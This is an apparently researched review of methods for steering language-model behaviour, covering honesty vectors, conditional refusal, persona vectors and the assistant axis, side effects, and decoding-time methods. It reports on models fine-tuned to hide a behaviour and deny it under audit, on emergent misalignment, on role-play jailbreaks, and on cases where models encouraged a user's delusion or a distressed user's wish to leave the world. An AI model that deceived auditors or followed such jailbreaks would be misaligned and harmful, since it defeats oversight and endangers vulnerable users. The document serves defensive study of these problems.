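The methods were also tested on a third trait, toxicity, which they had not been developed for. The fixed vector raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0. But when it was applied at the same strength three layers later, the steered model won only 6 percent of comparisons with the unsteered model on everyday requests, where 50 percent would mean no loss. The two selective methods raised the score to 83.1 and 79.0, and models steered with them won between 44 and 53 percent of these comparisons. Steering can reduce a model's ability, and it can also change behaviours it was not meant to affect.

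All three methods kept the trait in place through longer conversations. In 20 scenarios, some based on real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating, a simulated user asked about one concealed fact in each of five turns. In 40 others, a distressed user talked to the model for ten turns. However, the fixed vector also made Llama repeat itself. In the ten-turn conversations, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 percent, and coherence declined. With mirroring, repetition within replies stayed level.

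### The same direction in other settings

Herbster and colleagues used the hostile prompts as a controlled stand-in for misbehaviour with other causes. They then applied the same honesty direction to four situations they had not used to derive it.

The MASK benchmark pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts the one it gives without that pressure. Llama was honest in 53.6 percent of cases without steering, 75.5 percent with the mirror and 81.2 percent with the target method. Steering raised Qwen's honesty rate from 63.2 percent to between 76 and 79 percent. The gains were largest on questions about known facts and smaller on statistics.

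In Among Us, a game of hidden roles, impostors must deceive the other players, called crewmates. The researchers steered only the two impostors towards honesty. The crewmates' share of wins rose from 49 percent to 80 percent with the mirror and to 95 percent with the target method. They left out the fixed vector because an impostor with damaged abilities might lose simply by playing badly. The same doubt applies to the 95 percent, since the target method had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points. The mirror's 80 percent is better evidence that honesty caused the extra wins.

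AuditBench contains models that researchers have fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then tries to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 42 to 44 percent of cases without steering and in 83 to 91 percent when it could question the model under Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering. With the honesty vector that came with the benchmark, it succeeded in only 35 to 39 percent, so steering with a poor vector can give worse results than not steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both their training examples and their selective methods for the improvement, but the test does not separate the effects of the two.

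The last test concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering raised the score to 79.4 percent with the target method and 74.6 percent with the mirror, both well above the original. The honesty direction evidently repaired honesty better than it repaired the model's other misbehavior. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, and steering reduced it only to 24.2 percent with the target method and 20.8 percent with the mirror.

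The direction in the last two tests came from Llama before fine-tuning. A group could therefore derive a direction from a version it trusts and keep using it on later versions, at least while fine-tuning leaves that direction intact. The group can also make the change permanent by building the direction into the weights.

### Refusing only certain requests

Refusal shows most clearly why steering needs a condition. A vector that makes a model refuse will make it refuse everything. With one in place, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a second vector that works as a switch. Their method, CAST, compares the model's activations with a condition vector *c*, which represents a type of request, and adds the refusal vector *v* only if the match is close enough:

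*h*′ = *h* + *f* · α*v*, where *f* = 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between *h* and its projection onto *c*. At some layers, the switch turns on when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it. To build a condition for harmful requests, the researchers generated 90 prompts for each of 45 types of harm and paired each prompt with an ordinary instruction. They took the direction along which the model's activations on these pairs varied most, then used a computer search to find the best layer and threshold. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce. Users can join conditions with "or", for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content. They can also reverse a condition, so that a legal service declines anything that is not about law.

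CAST decides once for a whole answer, whereas Herbster and colleagues' methods decide at every token. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares several ways of making refusal selective, CAST's released code checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. This saves computation, but CAST cannot turn steering on later if a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

The switch can also fail badly on unfamiliar text. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, and every model scored 0 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The target method's MMLU loss had a similar cause. In both cases, two kinds of text determined the boundary, and a third kind fell on the wrong side of it.

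### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Deriving a good vector takes work because someone has to write the contrasting examples. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, automated this step for character traits. Given a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes five instructions that encourage it, five that discourage it and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under each instruction, and a judge discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour. The difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of instructions is called a persona vector. Developers can add this vector to the model's activations or subtract it from them. They can also monitor the projection of the activations onto the vector, for example to check whether fine-tuning has made the model more sycophantic.

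In a follow-up, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the character that has these traits. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded up to 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model fully adopted a role, and subtracted the result from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get the assistant axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving as its usual helpful self.

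In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. Harmful answers were more common further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, though drift did not always lead to harm. Attackers deliberately exploit the same weakness with jailbreaks that tell a model to play a harmful character. These jailbreaks produced harmful answers in 65 to 89 percent of cases, compared with at most 4.5 percent when the same questions came without a character.

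Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a floor under the projection:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection onto the axis, given by the unit vector *v*, and τ is the floor. The formula raises a projection below τ to exactly τ and changes nothing when the projection is above τ, because the minimum is then zero. In the earlier example, a floor of 2.3 would raise the tokens at 0.4 and 2.2 to 2.3 and leave the third at 4.0. Capping is therefore gentler than either of Herbster and colleagues' methods, which push a token past the boundary.

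The best floor was the 25th percentile of the projections in a large collection of ordinary and role-playing answers, close to the assistant's average projection. Capping one layer had little effect, so the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. This reduced harmful answers to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, without an overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers appear to have chosen the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

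The researchers also replayed conversations with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, Qwen was more cautious and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the message as a sign of serious distress. The user's messages were the same in both runs, so the replays do not show how a real person would have responded to the better answers.

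All of this work was in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) derived the axis separately in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. Across nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant cut harmful answers to a role-playing jailbreak from 51 to 23 percent, and the English axis did about as well as each language's own. Capping was a bigger problem, because the model's normal state lay below the English floor in each of the 30 other languages. Capping at that floor would therefore alter ordinary answers, most of all in languages with little text on the web. A developer who calibrates capping only in English would probably miss this.

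### How steering compares with a prompt

In Herbster and colleagues' results, Llama scored 93 for honesty with a good system prompt, and at most 77 with steering under a hostile prompt. An operator who controls the prompt can ask for honesty. Steering is more useful when an attacker controls the prompt or the problem comes from the model's weights.

Direct comparisons have mostly favoured prompts too. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method could make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated requests. Each test covered 500 concepts, and a judge gave a combined score from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a prompt scored 1.075, LoRA 0.602 and a difference of averages 0.322. Yet the difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text. Evidently,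 a direction that is good for detecting a concept in the activations can still be poor for making the model express it, a gap that Inference-Time Intervention was designed to close.

Sparse autoencoders did even worse, at 0.191. These networks split activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark had underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score. But LoRA also scored below prompting, so this result does not change the overall ranking.

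Herbster and colleagues blame much of the gap on poor training examples and a poor choice of layer. How specific the target is also seems to matter a great deal. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested the same kinds of behaviour at three levels of detail. At the broad level, the aim might be to express enthusiasm. The middle level asks for a particular manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the specific level for an exact wording, such as the word "hooray". The table shows scores for Gemma-2-9B from 0 to 4, averaged over language features, personality and sentiment:

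| Method | Broad | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Subtracting averages worked as well as a written instruction at the broad level but did almost nothing at the specific level. The two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, showed the same drop. Steering more strongly did not help, because the concept score often stayed low even as the answers got worse. Xu and colleagues think this partly explains why steering did so badly on AxBench, whose concepts are mostly quite specific.

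### Why steering handles broad traits better

Much of the failure likely comes from how the vector is derived. Enthusiasm affects most sentences in an answer, so it shows up clearly in an average over the whole text. The word "hooray" might be one token in two hundred, so averaging would dilute its effect. The trained vector in the last row supports this explanation. It is also a single direction, but gradient-based training found one that scored 1.92, while the one found by subtraction scored 0.09.

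The rest of the gap probably comes from pushing every token equally. An exact word belongs in only one or two places, and a constant push doesn't indicate where. With a prompt, attention lets the model draw on the instruction more at some tokens than at others. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this by taking answers a model had written when instructed to be sycophantic, running them through the model with and without that instruction, and subtracting the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

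They then built a steering method that imitates this pattern. It computes a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation, and the researchers train it to reproduce the effect of the prompt. This requires gradients through the language model, so it is not training-free. Its best version, which steers every layer, beat prompting on AxBench, with 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9-billion-parameter model. They also tested it on three persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), comparing methods at the coherence that prompting achieved:

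| Model | Prompt | Persona vector | Trained imitation, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

The persona vectors do poorly here even though the traits are broad, which looks inconsistent with Xu and colleagues' results. The scoring may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength with the best overall score, while Heyman and Vandeputte required the text to stay as coherent as prompted text. With a lower coherence standard, the persona vector on Qwen scored 74.8 instead of 34.8. Varying the strength by token was not essential, since a trained method that steered with constant strength at every layer also scored between 83.6 and 95.8. This was apparently because later layers moved its effect to the right tokens.

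For some instructions, none of these methods worked. A single direction for "use several sections" cannot specify whether to use two or three. On a test of formatting instructions, the trained methods worked better than the written instruction on only some of the models.

Another way to imitate a prompt is to steer only at the start. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, within a single attention head and with the rest of the context held fixed, changing one existing token can have the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. They therefore steer only one to five tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt, and let the model generate the rest without steering. Their vectors are differences between averages, so the method needs no training. Across four models and five tasks, it often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more of the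 models' general ability. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the model then continued the refusal without further steering.

Such brief steering may not be enough against a hostile prompt. Herbster and colleagues got much weaker results when they did not steer the prompt's tokens, and Zhu and Zhu did not test steering against a system prompt that opposed it. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that whether steering beats prompting depends on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box, which the models tend to do anyway. Steering did better at making models refuse harmful requests and, against their habit, write the answer without a box.

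A user with access to the weights can also combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte reran a method by Stolfo and colleagues that adds a difference-of-averages vector while keeping the instruction in the prompt. Accuracy on the formatting test rose from 72.5 to 81.7 percent on Phi-3-mini and from 66.8 to 79.0 percent on Gemma-2-2B. It rose by 3 points on Gemma-2-9B and by less than 1 on Mistral-7B. The two models that gained most also lost about 5 points of coherence.

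## What else changes when a model is steered?

A steering vector meant to change one behaviour usually changes others too. For example, steering Llama towards honesty lowered its MMLU score. Steering can also change how much a model writes, how readily it flatters the user and which political opinions it agrees with. On some inputs, it moves the intended behaviour in the wrong direction. Researchers can now predict some of these effects and reduce others.

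### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, including initiative, empathy, thoroughness and detecting harmful intent, in areas such as coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety. They derived a difference-of-averages vector for each behaviour in three open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied each vector at five strengths. At each strength, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times, which produced about 128,000 answers per model. The prompts ranged from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions, so that every behaviour had a chance to appear. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

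For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the scores to the steering strength. They averaged the slopes over all the prompts and entered the result in a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. Multiplying the slope by the range of strengths gives the total effect. For example, if a vector for short answers lowers the score for giving examples by 8 points per unit of strength, and the range is 0.1, the total effect is −0.8 points. The researchers used only strengths at which the text stayed fluent, so broken text does not explain the effects.

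Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Each was also tested for side effects on other behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, 33 percent of the pairings of a vector with another behaviour showed a statistically significant side effect, as did about half on the other two models. Each vector therefore had 22 to 33 side effects on average, depending on the model. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. Some effects were much larger, such as a 1.09-point rise in Gemma-3-4B's initiative score when it was steered to explain policies clearly. Steering it towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected only 9.

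One pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix. Many vectors made the model either more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or terser. Answer length explained at most 19 percent of the effects, so the elaborate answers were not just longer. The pattern was much weaker in unsteered answers, which suggests that steering produced it. Anyone who steers a model should therefore check whether it explains too much or too little. That check would not be enough, because about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed this pattern from the data.

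### Forecasting a side effect

Cosine similarity between two steering vectors only weakly predicts how steering one behaviour will affect another. Some developers use it to check for side effects, comparing a new vector with, for example, the direction for refusal. It explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 percent. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, but the effects often depend on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where both were significant, so cosine similarity must be wrong about one effect in each of those pairs.

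Ong and colleagues' forecast treats the two behaviours differently. The steering vector *v* represents the behaviour that the user wants to change, and a probe *r* represents the behaviour that might change with it. The researchers fit each probe to ordinary, unsteered answers, using activations from a layer four to five layers after the steered one. They also fit a matrix *W* that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer. The forecast for the effect of steering A on behaviour B is then

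predicted effect of A on B = ⟨*Wv*<sub>A</sub>, *r*<sub>B</sub>⟩

where the brackets mean a dot product. Suppose that the layers in between change nothing, the steering vectors are *v*<sub>A</sub> = (1, 0) and *v*<sub>B</sub> = (0.6, 0.8), and the probes are *r*<sub>A</sub> = (1, −1) and *r*<sub>B</sub> = (0.5, 0.2). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.6 in either order. Steering A should change B by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5, while steering B should change A by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. The forecast can therefore have a different sign in each direction.

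Fitting the probes and the matrix required 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. For the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general.

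The researchers evaluated the forecasts only for behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, and they used a language model to score the answers. When one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the model's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet a preset standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours. Even among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction wrong at least one time in five, so it is more useful for choosing which behaviours to test than for replacing the tests.

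### Trade-offs between truthfulness, fairness and safety

Steering that improves one part of trustworthiness can worsen another. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, where they steered AmberChat, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows percentages for vectors derived from AmberChat itself. Higher is better except in the last row.

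| | No steering | Steered for truthfulness | Steered for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers | 37.3 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Fairness | 53.8 | 45.8 | 58.3 |
| Robustness to altered text | 57.6 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| Privacy | 50.6 | 51.9 | 50.6 |
| Toxic answers | 9.2 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

Steering for truthfulness cut toxic answers by about two thirds but lowered the scores for fairness and robustness. Steering for fairness lowered truthfulness. The evidence about fairness is weaker than it looks, because even before steering, AmberChat scored only slightly above the roughly 50 percent that guessing would get on the two-choice fairness and robustness tests.

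*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly, comparing five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B across nine aspects of safety and 18 datasets. It measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so a rise from 80 to 84 percent would count as 20 percent. Steering against bias always closed less than 20 percent of the gap, perhaps because the models already scored well. Steering against made-up facts improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50 percent with two of the methods but hardly worked on Gemma or Qwen.

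The side effects were largest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and for moral and political judgement. These scores typically moved by about 5 percent on two of the models and by more than 10 percent on Llama. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28 percent and Llama's to the right by up to 25 percent. A group that tested only for hallucination could easily miss such a change. Even the two measures of bias could conflict, since steering that reduced stereotyped answers on Qwen sometimes made the model agree more often with toxic statements about social groups.

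Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percent, which seems at odds with the large MMLU losses in Herbster and colleagues' tests. The difference may be due to a filter that Siu and colleagues used to discard any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they left out this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The filter needs only forward passes, so anyone who already has access to the activations can add this precaution with little extra compute.

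Conditional steering in the style of CAST usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects than unconditional steering. It worked less well for bias, because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions and the condition failed to tell them apart. On Llama, conditional steering against one form of hallucination still made the model more biased and worse at moral judgement.

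### How strongly should a model be steered?

Stronger steering generally increases both the intended effect and the damage, but at different rates. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, alignment at first grows in proportion to the steering strength α, while helpfulness falls in proportion to α². A small amount of steering can therefore improve alignment a lot while reducing helpfulness only slightly.

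They define alignment *B* as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness *P* is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If *B*₀ and *P*₀ are the values without steering, the two results are

*B* ≥ tanh(*k*α + artanh *B*₀)

*P* ≤ *P*₀ / [*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) · *c* · (1 + *q*²α²/2)]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. The constant *k* sets how fast alignment improves, *q* sets how fast helpfulness declines, and *c*, which is at most 1, describes how tight the second bound is.

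The results rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final activations grows in proportion to the steering strength.
- For the behaviour being steered, this change raises the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin.
- For unrelated questions, the change acts like random noise on the logits of the most likely tokens. The bound on helpfulness then holds with probability 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of those tokens, or 80 percent for ten tokens.

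The last two assumptions explain the different rates. Steering favours all the aligned answers at once, so alignment improves immediately. On an unrelated question, it raises the logits of some wrong answers and lowers those of others. These changes nearly cancel, but not fully, because softmax uses exponentials. Raising a logit by 0.5 multiplies that token's weight by 1.65 and lowering it by 0.5 multiplies it by 0.61, for an average of 1.13. With changes of 1, the average is 1.54. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the extra weight on wrong answers, from 0.13 to 0.54.

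Suppose a model gives aligned answers half the time (*B*₀ = 0) and answers 80 percent of unrelated questions correctly. Let *k* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, and assume both bounds are exact. The share of aligned answers is (1 + *B*)/2.

| Strength α | Aligned answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 130.0 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 151.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 72.7 | 160.8 |
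| 2.5 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 161.6 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 65.3 | 160.6 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 57.1 | 155.3 |

The first unit of steering strength raises alignment by 23 points and lowers accuracy by 2. Increasing the strength from 3 to 4 raises alignment by less than 3 points and lowers accuracy by more than 8. If both percentages matter equally, the best strength is about 2.5. If alignment matters twice as much, the best strength is about 3.1.

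Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 13B showed curves of the predicted shape. At a strength of 2.5, alignment had changed from negative to positive, and the loss on MMLU questions was still moderate. The theory is less reliable for choosing an exact strength. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.1 to 0.4 from the model's activations, but at 0.5 to 3 by fitting the formula to its behaviour. A user therefore has to measure both curves on the model being steered. The assumption of random noise also suits exam questions better than the behaviours in Ong and colleagues' matrix, where the side effects followed a clear pattern.

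Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough steering can guarantee an aligned answer to any prompt. But in their second formula, helpfulness approaches zero at very high strengths, which makes the guarantee less useful. The guarantee also requires steering to favour aligned answers on every prompt, and in practice it often doesn't.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The researchers measured how the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other changed as they increased the steering strength. A positive slope means steering works on that question, and a negative slope means it does the opposite of what the user intended.

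Averages can hide such failures. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5 and the vector appears to work. Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for some inputs in every dataset, and for almost half of the inputs in several.

The answer format was part of the cause. On some datasets, the vector worked better when the target answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or option B rather than option A. The researchers had balanced these formats when they derived the vectors, so balancing the examples isn't enough to prevent the problem. Steering usually still worked when they added instructions to the prompt, but less strongly on average. It carried over best when the model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. That is a drawback for safety, where people often want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise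 do.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on curvature in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They measured how the probability of a suitable first token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, responds to small changes in the steering vector. A tiny change in a "sharp" direction has a large effect that varies from one input to another, while a change in a "flat" direction has a small but consistent effect. An ordinary steering vector contains a little of both, and they suggest that the sharp part reflects surface features such as word patterns and answer format. This would fit Tan and colleagues' results, although Azizi and colleagues used their own tasks instead of the 40 datasets.

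The proposed remedy is to remove the 15 sharpest directions from the vector. In a simplified example, if a vector is (10, 2) and only the second coordinate is sharp, the cleaned vector is (10, 0). This removes about 4 percent of the squared length (4 of 104), and the cosine similarity to the original is 0.98. In the real vectors, the sharp part made up 1 to 5 percent of the squared length.

The researchers first steered with the sharp part alone, and the less suitable token was then the more probable one for 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Random directions gave rates of 60 to 86 percent in most cases, so the tests on full answers are better evidence. In those tests, cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 comparisons, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal on three models. For example, the original vector meant to strengthen refusals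 reduced Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests from 78 percent to between 36 and 44 percent, while the cleaned version raised it to between 88 and 98 percent. On sycophancy, however, the cleaned vectors mainly did less harm to honesty than the originals, so a user should compare a cleaned vector with no steering as well as with the original.

The whole procedure takes less than two minutes per layer on one GPU and adds no overhead when the model runs. It is a borderline training-free method because it computes gradients through the model but does not use them to train anything.

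### Removing the part that weakens refusals

Steering a model towards an innocent trait can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that this damage comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. They remove it by subtraction:

*v*\* = *v* − ⟨*r̂*, *v*⟩*r̂*

Here *r̂* is a direction of length one, and the formula removes everything in *v* that points along it. Removing the model's known refusal direction helped only a little, and Li and Kasneci instead find *r̂* by gradient descent. The main aim is to make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. The steering effect must also stay close to the original, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. The procedure automatically gives each of these two constraints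 more weight whenever the current solution violates it. The language model stays frozen, but the method counts as training under Si and colleagues' definition because it optimises a helper by gradient descent.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three steered traits and seven attack scenarios.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
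| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and brought Llama close to its original level of safety. Safety also improved against three types of attack that the researchers had not used to find the direction. The vectors kept 105 percent of their intended effect on the smaller Qwen model, 88 percent on the larger one and 113 percent on Llama. On XSTest, the models refused harmless prompts at most 3.2 points more often than they did without steering.

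Both constraints were necessary. In one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points without the limit on them and by 50 points without either constraint. Removing more than one direction didn't help much. On the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions reduced successful attacks slightly more than removing one, but halved the intended effect.

Li and Kasneci's earlier work found that a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicts how much it weakens safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and changes in refusal. The results may differ because Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline prompts, while Li and Kasneci studied deliberate attacks. Either way, a low similarity score alone does not show that a vector is safe. Li and Kasneci's correction protects only what its objective and constraints measure, so anyone using it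 would still have to check for other changes, such as the political shifts that Siu and colleagues found.

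## Can better answers be selected while the model writes?

Steering changes a model's activations, while decoding methods act after the model has scored every possible next token. They adjust the scores, take a few words from another model, or generate several answers and keep the best one. Most work only if the model already gives the better token or answer a reasonable probability. Those that use a second model to judge quality also depend on how well that model judges.

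### Subtracting a worse prediction

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions of the next token, one of which should be worse than the other. A token that scores highly in both may be merely common or plausible, so the method subtracts part of the worse prediction:

new logit = logit − weight × reference logit

Suppose a model gives two tokens logits of 2.0 and 1.5, so it would choose the first. The worse reference gives them 1.8 and 0.2. Subtracting the reference's logits with a weight of 0.5 gives 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so the model chooses the second token.

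An early version took its reference from a smaller model. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, took it from the model's own earlier layers. They multiplied an earlier layer's vector by the model's output matrix, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones. DoLa scores each token *x* by the difference

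log *q*<sub>N</sub>(*x*) − log *q*<sub>M</sub>(*x*)

where *q*<sub>N</sub> is the final layer's probability and *q*<sub>M</sub> that of an earlier layer, M. At each token, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.

This formula scores tokens by relative growth, which can favor irrelevant ones. If "Olympia" rises from 10 to 50 percent, it grows by a factor of 5, but an irrelevant token that rises from 0.001 to 0.02 percent grows by a factor of 20 and would score higher. DoLa therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.

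On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9 to 40.8 percent on LLaMA-7B and from 31.7 to 49.1 percent on LLaMA-33B. The gain on LLaMA-33B came entirely from informative answers, whose share rose from 69.0 to 92.4 percent, mainly because the model answered more of the questions. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. Using a smaller model as the reference instead raised LLaMA-33B's share of truthful answers to 81.5 percent, but the model declined to answer 62.7 percent of the questions.

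Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, got their reference from a bad prompt. ROSE runs the same model twice for each token, once with a safety system prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt that asks for harmful behaviour:

new logit = logit with safety prompt − α × logit with reverse prompt

It then appends the chosen token to both texts and repeats. The researchers tried reverse prompts made of random words, prompts with key words swapped for their opposites, and fluent rewritten instructions, which generally worked best. Safety scores rose by up to 14 points on older models such as Alpaca, though the average gain on a multiple-choice safety test was only about 1 point. They compared replies on only the harmful prompts in XSTest, so that comparison could not reveal over-refusal.

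Pan and colleagues describe a related method, CoCA, which instead measures how a safety prompt changes the logits and then amplifies that change. None of these methods needs training, but they all need the full list of logits, and DoLa also needs the activations of earlier layers.

### Borrowing a small model's tuning

The same kind of arithmetic can transfer the effect of post-training from a small model to a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used a small model in two versions, before and after tuning, and added the difference to the large base model's logits:

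new logit = large base + small tuned − small base

For example, a large base model might give a popular misconception a logit of 3.0 and the truth 2.0. If tuning changed a small model's logits for the same two answers from 2.0 and 1.5 to 1.0 and 2.5, the differences are −1.0 and +1.0. Adding them to the large model's logits gives 2.0 and 3.0, so the truth now has the higher logit.

The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model. The table gives percentages:

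| | Large base model | With proxy-tuning | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truthful answers, written freely | 60.0 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| Truthful answers, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| School mathematics | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |

Averaged over five tests, proxy-tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between the base model and the tuned version, but it closed only 53 percent of the gap in mathematics. Avoiding toxic text seems to transfer from a small model more easily than solving problems does.

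Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token, and they must share a vocabulary. It avoids training only if someone has already released both the tuned and untuned versions of a small model, as Meta did with Llama 2.

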